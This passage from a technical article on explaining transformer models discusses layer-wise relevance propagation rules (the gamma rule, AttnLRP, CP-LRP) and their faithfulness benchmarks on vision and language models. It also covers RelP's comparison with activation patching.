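$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^{\pm}}{z_k + \gamma \sum_i z_{ik}^{\pm}}\,R_k ,$$

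with the plus sign if $z_k$ is positive and the minus sign otherwise. As $\gamma$ grows, only contributions with the same sign as the total still count. All the shares are then non-negative, as they are under the z-plus rule.

On ViT-B-16, an image transformer, the faithfulness score was 2.53 for CP-LRP with epsilon-LRP, 6.06 for CP-LRP with the gamma rule, and 6.19 for AttnLRP with the gamma rule. Nearly all the improvement came from the gamma rule's suppression of opposing contributions, the step that causes convergence in other networks. Like the earlier occlusion tests, this score doesn't measure whether the heatmap changes with the class.

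Whether these heatmaps converge can only be inferred until someone tests whether they change when the target class is switched. Some features of the architecture should slow or limit convergence. The linear layers inside the attention module keep their signed rule. The feed-forward layers mix only the entries of one token's vector, much like a 1×1 convolution, so on their own they can cause only local convergence.

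Third, skip connections slow convergence. Suppose that all shares are non-negative, that the skip connection, which carries an unchanged copy of a block's input, receives 80% of the relevance, and that the block alone would shrink the difference between two classes' relevance to 30% of its size. Together, the two paths shrink it to at most $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.86$ of its size. After 12 blocks, up to 16% of the difference can remain, compared with less than a millionth without skip connections. Achtibat and colleagues write that $\gamma$ has to be tuned to the model and dataset. A very large value would make convergence more likely. They also apply the z-plus rule to the softmax in image transformers, which removes another source of negative relevance.

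### The same function, different heatmaps

Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same explanation. Gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function. LRP-0 also meets it in a ReLU network if its denominators include the biases. Other LRP rules can violate it. In the two-class network, moving the subtraction one layer down left both logits unchanged but altered the heatmaps produced by a composite rule.

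You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, prove that AttnLRP's rule for products violates the requirement as well. Take $f = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that the output is 24. A network can multiply the first two inputs first or the last two:

| Order of multiplication | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
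| $x_1\,(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

If a network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, AttnLRP's equal-split rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 6 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, the rule gives 12 to $x_1$ and 6 each to $x_2$ and $x_3$. Setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks, so nothing in the function's behaviour justifies ranking $x_1$ below or above $x_3$. If a program multiplied all three inputs in a single step, the rule would give each 8.

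To test whether AttnLRP gives equivalent models the same heatmaps, You and colleagues trained a small attention network without a softmax on handwritten digits, reaching 85% accuracy. Without the softmax, multiplying queries, keys and values in either order gives the same result, so they compared two versions with the same weights but different orders. AttnLRP's heatmaps for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, whereas those of integrated gradients were identical.

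They also compared each heatmap with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in the logit when one pixel is set to zero. AttnLRP's correlations with these scores were 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients, which satisfies implementation invariance, also did poorly, at −0.37, so satisfying that property does not guarantee a faithful heatmap.

The practical harm in standard transformers is less certain. The softmax between the two products prevents simply reordering them, and You and colleagues say only that standard attention may have the same problem. But the proof does show that AttnLRP's equal split depends on how the calculation is arranged. This could matter for tools that apply LRP to each operation in a recorded computation graph, such as DynamicLRP (*Always Keep Your Promises*, 2025), because two ways of writing the same product could produce different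 relevances.

You et al. suggest treating a whole attention block as one unit, much as LRP users already merge batch normalisation into the preceding layer of an image network. They leave developing such a rule to future work.

### Removing one word or many

Achtibat and colleagues evaluated AttnLRP on much larger models. For two tasks with the language model LLaMa 2-7b, they removed tokens once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, then measured the area between the two resulting curves. For Mixtral 8x7b, they checked how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer to a question about a text. Higher is better in every column.

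| Method | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, next word | Mixtral, answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

The first two columns are evidence of faithfulness, with the usual reservations about altered inputs. Achtibat and colleagues describe the last column as a test of plausibility, since it assumes that the model relied only on the marked answer.

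You et al. obtained a different ranking with BERT, an older 12-layer language model. They masked one token at a time and correlated the change in the logit with each method's scores. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and measured the difference between the two curves.

| Method | SST, leave-one-out | SST, cumulative | IMDB, leave-one-out | IMDB, cumulative |
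|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on the short SST reviews, but the two methods agree with it almost equally well on the long IMDB reviews. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's errors to its linear approximation of the softmax, which can miss large effects, and to the even attention that a softmax produces when there is no evidence.

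They then switched individual layers of AttnLRP to CP-LRP's treatment. On SST, changing only layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly more than changing all 12, while changing the first five raised it only to 0.26. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this less well, since changing the first seven to nine layers gave the best correlation, 0.30, and changing only the last two lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20.

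Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. On IMDB, its ranking scores less than half as well as either LRP method when tokens are removed cumulatively. A long review often repeats the same point, so removing one word may change little even if the model relies on words of that kind. The SST result shows only that AttnLRP predicts the effect of single deletions poorly.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP's largest advantage in Mixtral, which adds gated layers and a softmax that routes tokens between subnetworks. In Flan-T5-XL, which they describe as using only standard attention layers, the advantage was small (0.94 against 0.91). For standard image transformers, they recommend bypassing the softmax, as CP-LRP does, when computing time matters.

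### Comparison with activation patching

A heatmap over words shows little about which parts of a language model produced the answer. Researchers use activation patching to identify those parts. They run the model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its activation on a second prompt, and measure how the output changes. This intervenes on each component directly but takes a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient. RelP, a method from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, replaces the gradient with LRP coefficients.

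The test of RelP used 100 pairs of prompts of the form "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a book to A", with the two names swapped in the second prompt. The output was the difference between the two names' logits. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for the gradient estimates and 0.956 for the RelP estimates. RelP also did better overall across eight models, with the largest gains for the feed-forward layers and the residual stream.

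This study provides the strongest experimental support for LRP in transformers because it compares LRP coefficients with the measured effects of changing the network's computation. It also bears on class-insensitivity, though it was not designed to test that. LRP coefficients are linear in the relevance at the output, so the coefficients for a difference between two logits equal the coefficients for one logit minus those for the other. If LRP gave nearly the same coefficients for both names, the subtraction would leave almost nothing to correlate with the measured effects. The result therefore suggests that the coefficients distinguish between the two names.

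RelP holds the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, so its success does not support AttnLRP's softmax rule. It also compares two actual prompts, which avoids the implicit zero reference of an ordinary LRP heatmap. The test covers one highly regular task, on models ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Like the AttnLRP and leave-one-out studies, it predates the models of 2026, so its results may not hold for those models.
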